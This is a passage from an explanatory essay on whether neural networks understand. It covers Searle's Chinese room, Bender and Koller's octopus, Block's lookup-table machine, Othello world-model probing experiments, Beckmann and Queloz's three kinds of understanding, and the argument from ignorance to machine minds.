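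Critics can sometimes prove that a mechanism rules out an ability. For example, a single logistic unit can't compute "exclusive or" because it only weighs and adds its inputs, and four short inequalities show that no choice of weights works. Nobody has a comparable proof that multiplying matrices rules out understanding. Describing a neural network as only multiplying matrices is also inaccurate, because it leaves out the nonlinear functions between the layers.

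Another problem with saying that a model "only predicts the next word" is that this describes what the model is trained to do, not how it does it. Keller and Eisenmann blame misconceptions about optimisation for the belief that a simple objective can produce only memorised patterns.

### Arguments that supply the missing premise

Leibniz imagined visiting a thinking machine the size of a mill and argued that its moving parts could not explain perception. He concluded that perception must belong to simple substances and not to machines. The argument is weak if it is about abilities, because the three-unit network can compute "exclusive or" even though a visitor wouldn't find that ability in any single unit. It is harder to dismiss if it is about conscious experience, because many philosophers think a full account of the parts would still leave experience unexplained. But a visitor to an enlarged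 brain would see only cells exchanging chemicals, so the thought experiment gives no reason to think that brains have something networks lack.

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, John Searle (1980) argues from the premise that rules about the shapes of symbols don't fix what the symbols mean. He imagines himself locked in a room with a rulebook in English for handling Chinese characters. People pass in questions in Chinese, and he matches the shapes, follows the rules and passes out excellent answers without understanding a word of Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so he concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

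The best-known objection is that Searle is only part of the system, and that the whole room understands Chinese. He answers that he could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand. But he assumes that whatever understands Chinese would have to be the same subject as the English speaker who follows the rules, and people who raise the objection deny this.

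Other critics would put the program in a robot, so that cameras and limbs connect its symbols to things. Searle replies that the cameras would only send more symbols into the room. Others imagine a program that copies every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replaces this program with a man who opens and closes water valves in the same pattern, and says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. This reply is harder to accept, because no single neuron in a Chinese speaker understands Chinese either. Searle thinks brains have causal powers that the pipes lack, but he leaves it to biologists to discover what those powers are.

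In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller rely on a narrower premise about learning. They define meaning as the link between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. A system trained only on text is given the expressions but not the intentions, so in their view it has no way to learn what speakers intend.

They illustrate this with two English speakers stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages, and eventually cuts the line and answers in place of one islander. It manages small talk, and may even get by when the other islander describes a new coconut catapult, since vague praise will do. But when a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus can't help,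 because it has never connected the words with bears or sticks.

Bender and Koller's premise applies to fewer systems than Searle's, because it concerns learning from form alone and many current models also train on images and sound. It also leaves room for experiments. Text carries traces of the world it describes, and researchers can measure how much of that world a model can recover from them.

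### A machine that looks everything up

Searle's argument treats all programs alike. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) gives a reason to care which program a machine runs. Block imagines programmers writing down every sensible conversation of a certain length. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. The machine could pass for a person, although it only looks up replies. Millière and Buckner write that most philosophers agree that it isn't intelligent and share Block's conclusion that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour.

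No real computer could hold Block's table. If a judge could choose among only 1,000 remarks at each of 30 turns, there would be 1,000^30, or 10^90, conversations to store, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. A language model with about a trillion weights must therefore do something other than look up replies at least some of the time. But it could still look up the answers to common questions, and networks have memorised random labels for millions of examples, where there was no rule to learn. Millière and Buckner therefore treat the lookup table as a default explanation that evidence has to overturn.

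Tests of behaviour often can't overturn the claim that a model does not understand. Keller and Eisenmann describe a puzzle in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and so wrongly believes it contains chocolate. GPT-3.5 could say what the person would believe, which seems to require some grasp of other minds. In 2023 Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so the popcorn was visible, and the model often still answered that the person would believe the label, which looks like memorisation. Two years later, other researchers found that many such mistakes disappeared when the text spelled out what a transparent bag lets a person see. The model may have lacked knowledge about transparent bags rather than about beliefs, but researchers couldn't tell which from its answers alone.

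### A board that nobody showed the network

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 grid. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves therefore shows which squares are occupied, but working out the colours requires tracking every colour change.

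Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games made of random legal moves. Each game was a sequence of tokens, each standing for a move to one of the 60 squares where players can move, and the model learned to predict the next token. The training data did not include the rules or any description of the board. On new games, the model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

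To rule out memorisation, the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without the games that began with it, a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate on test games was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to read the colour of each square from the network's activations. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the network's best layer. The same kind of probe was wrong 26% of the time on a network with random weights, so training had added most of the information.

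The most important test was whether the network used this information. The researchers altered the activations until the probe indicated that one disc had changed colour, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the alteration. The method worked equally well for boards that no legal game could produce, which therefore could not have appeared in the network's training data.

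The failure of the linear probes left room for doubt, because a flexible probe can do some of the computing itself. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, removed much of that doubt by training linear probes to identify whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of whether it was black or white. These probes reached 99.6% accuracy. The researchers could also change a disc's owner in the model's representation by adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations, which worked as well as the earlier, more complicated method.

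But they also found that, from about the middle of the game, the network sometimes computed the right moves in an earlier layer than the one where its representation of the full board was correct. This became more common as the board filled up. The network may have a shortcut for positions with few empty squares. Altering the board representation still changed its moves late in the game, though, so it seems to use both the shortcut and the board.

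### How much of the board is there

Predicting legal moves is weaker evidence of a world model than it seems. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until all are full. Columns are rarely full, so a program that picks them at random and keeps no record of the board will make legal moves in over 99% of positions.

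They proposed stricter tests. A model that tracks the board should allow the same continuations after two openings that lead to the same board, and it should distinguish between openings that lead to different boards. Li and colleagues' network, trained on random games, did well on both tests. A second network, which they had trained on about 112,000 championship games, did badly. It treated most pairs of equivalent openings differently, and it broke down at once when the researchers forced it to make unusual moves. Training on random games seems to have led to a better grasp of the board than training on expert ones, perhaps because there were far more random games and they covered stranger positions.

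The same paper shows that even a good probe result can mislead. The researchers trained transformers on directions for journeys through Manhattan. The best model almost always chose a legal turn, and a probe could read its location with 99% accuracy. But when the researchers reconstructed a street map from its routes, the map included streets that ran in impossible directions or had to pass over other streets. Another model found valid routes 99% of the time. When the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with the legal turn it rated least likely, its success rate fell to 66%. When they replaced 10%, it fell to 6%.

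Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether networks trained on Othello use the board position in new tasks. They gave every board a random label of 0 or 1, trained the networks on a few examples, and checked whether they gave the same label to different move sequences that reach the same board. A transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.703, where 1 is perfect, and one that started from random weights scored 0.708, so training on Othello had given no advantage.

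When the team trained a network to draw the board, it often got squares wrong, but the incorrect board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the correct one. The network had apparently kept only enough information about the board to determine the legal moves. A transformer trained on planets' orbits had a similar limitation. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, but when researchers retrained it to predict the force of gravity, its predictions implied a different, nonsensical law for each sample of solar systems.

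Other researchers doubt that even the original task involves one coherent model of the board. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found the board model to be fragmented. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, that study found rules that apply only when a particular square is played and certain neighbouring squares are occupied, as well as neurons that track how far the game has progressed and favour edge squares late in the game.

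These results are compatible. The interventions are strong evidence that the network trained on random games uses something like a board to choose its moves, which a lookup table wouldn't do. The later tests suggest that the network assembles this board from many local rules and can't use it for other purposes. A person who understood Othello could say who had more discs without having to learn the board again.

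For Bender and Koller, the experiments also don't show that the network has learned what its tokens refer to. The 60 tokens are arbitrary, and the same lists could record another game with the same structure, played with lamps that switch each other on and off. The network has recovered the structure from form alone, which is more than a sceptic might have expected, but nothing in it connects that structure with discs rather than lamps. The researchers made that connection when they labelled the data for their probes.

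### Three kinds of understanding in one model

Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz, the authors of *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, start from the idea that to understand something is to grasp how its parts connect. They distinguish three kinds of understanding:

- **Conceptual understanding** connects different appearances of one thing. Their example is the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet.
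- **State-of-the-world understanding** connects concepts into facts, such as Marie Curie's having been a physicist, and may keep track of facts that change, as on the Othello board.
- **Principled understanding** connects many facts through a rule. The network that stopped memorising sums and began to add by rotation is their main case.

Beckmann and Queloz consider an objection based on climate models. An expert could find the jet stream in the numbers of a simulated atmosphere, although no variable stands for it, and nobody would say that the simulation understands jet streams. Perhaps the Othello network likewise encodes the board without understanding it. Beckmann and Queloz reply that the board is easy to read with linear probes, that the network seems to arrange neighbouring squares near each other, and that changing the encoded board changes the network's moves. The point about changing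 the board doesn't separate the two cases, since altering the winds in a jet stream would also change the simulated weather. The point about linear probes is better, though it shows only that the information is in a convenient form.

Pocket calculators are also a problem for Beckmann and Queloz's account, because they carry out a general rule for addition, yet most people would say they don't understand it. Beckmann and Queloz can answer that a model reaches principled understanding by discovering the rule, which no calculator did. But then if an engineer copied the trained network's weights into a second machine, the copy would lack the original's understanding despite being identical to it.

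They don't claim that models always work in these ways. They describe a language model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms of very different quality, which often run side by side. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one path responds to "plays" and "sport" and favours sports in general, while another responds to the name and favours basketball.

Sometimes a poor mechanism overrides a good one. Researchers found a circuit for judging whether an argument is logically valid, but models were still less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises were absurd, such as "All apples are vegetations". There is also evidence that researchers can partly separate recall from reasoning. In one study, removing weights that mattered for only a few inputs reduced a model's ability to recite text from memory but left most of its logical reasoning intact. A correct answer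 may therefore come from a rule, a memory or both, so we have to judge whether the model understood separately for each task.

Researchers can find out by experiment which method a model used, whether that method would still work in a new setting, and whether the model's own account of it is true. Two people could agree on all this and still disagree about whether the model understands. Someone who shares Beckmann and Queloz's theory will count the rotation circuit as a modest case of understanding. Bender and Koller would want a link to things outside the text. Searle's premise applies to every program, so no circuit, however sophisticated, could count against it. Anyone who thinks understanding requires conscious experience needs a theory of consciousness before measuring a network can help settle the question.

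### From ignorance to minds

Some people make the opposite mistake of inferring that large models may be conscious because nobody understands how the models work or how consciousness arises. Nobody can predict a hurricane's exact path three weeks ahead either, but few people take this as a sign that hurricanes have minds.

The argument sounds better than it is because "may" has two meanings. If it means that nobody has ruled something out, the conclusion is true but weak. If it means that the ignorance makes a mind more likely, the conclusion needs a reason to expect more ignorance about systems with minds than about equally complicated systems without them. Suppose someone gives a model a 10% chance of having a mind, and thinks that a network of its size had a 95% chance of being poorly understood either way. The probability after learning that it is poorly understood is

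(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.10

so it hasn't changed. People who know only that some machine is baffling might reasonably raise their estimate a little, since that rules out thermostats. But anyone who already knows how big and complicated the model is learns nothing more about its mind from the fact that it is baffling.

If we don't know what is inside a network, we have reason to doubt confident denials that depend on knowing it. Before 2022, for example, anyone who said that a network trained on lists of Othello moves obviously contained nothing like a board would have been guessing.

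A complete explanation of how a model works would not show that it has no mind. If it did, then neuroscientists who fully explained how the human brain works would have shown that people have no minds.
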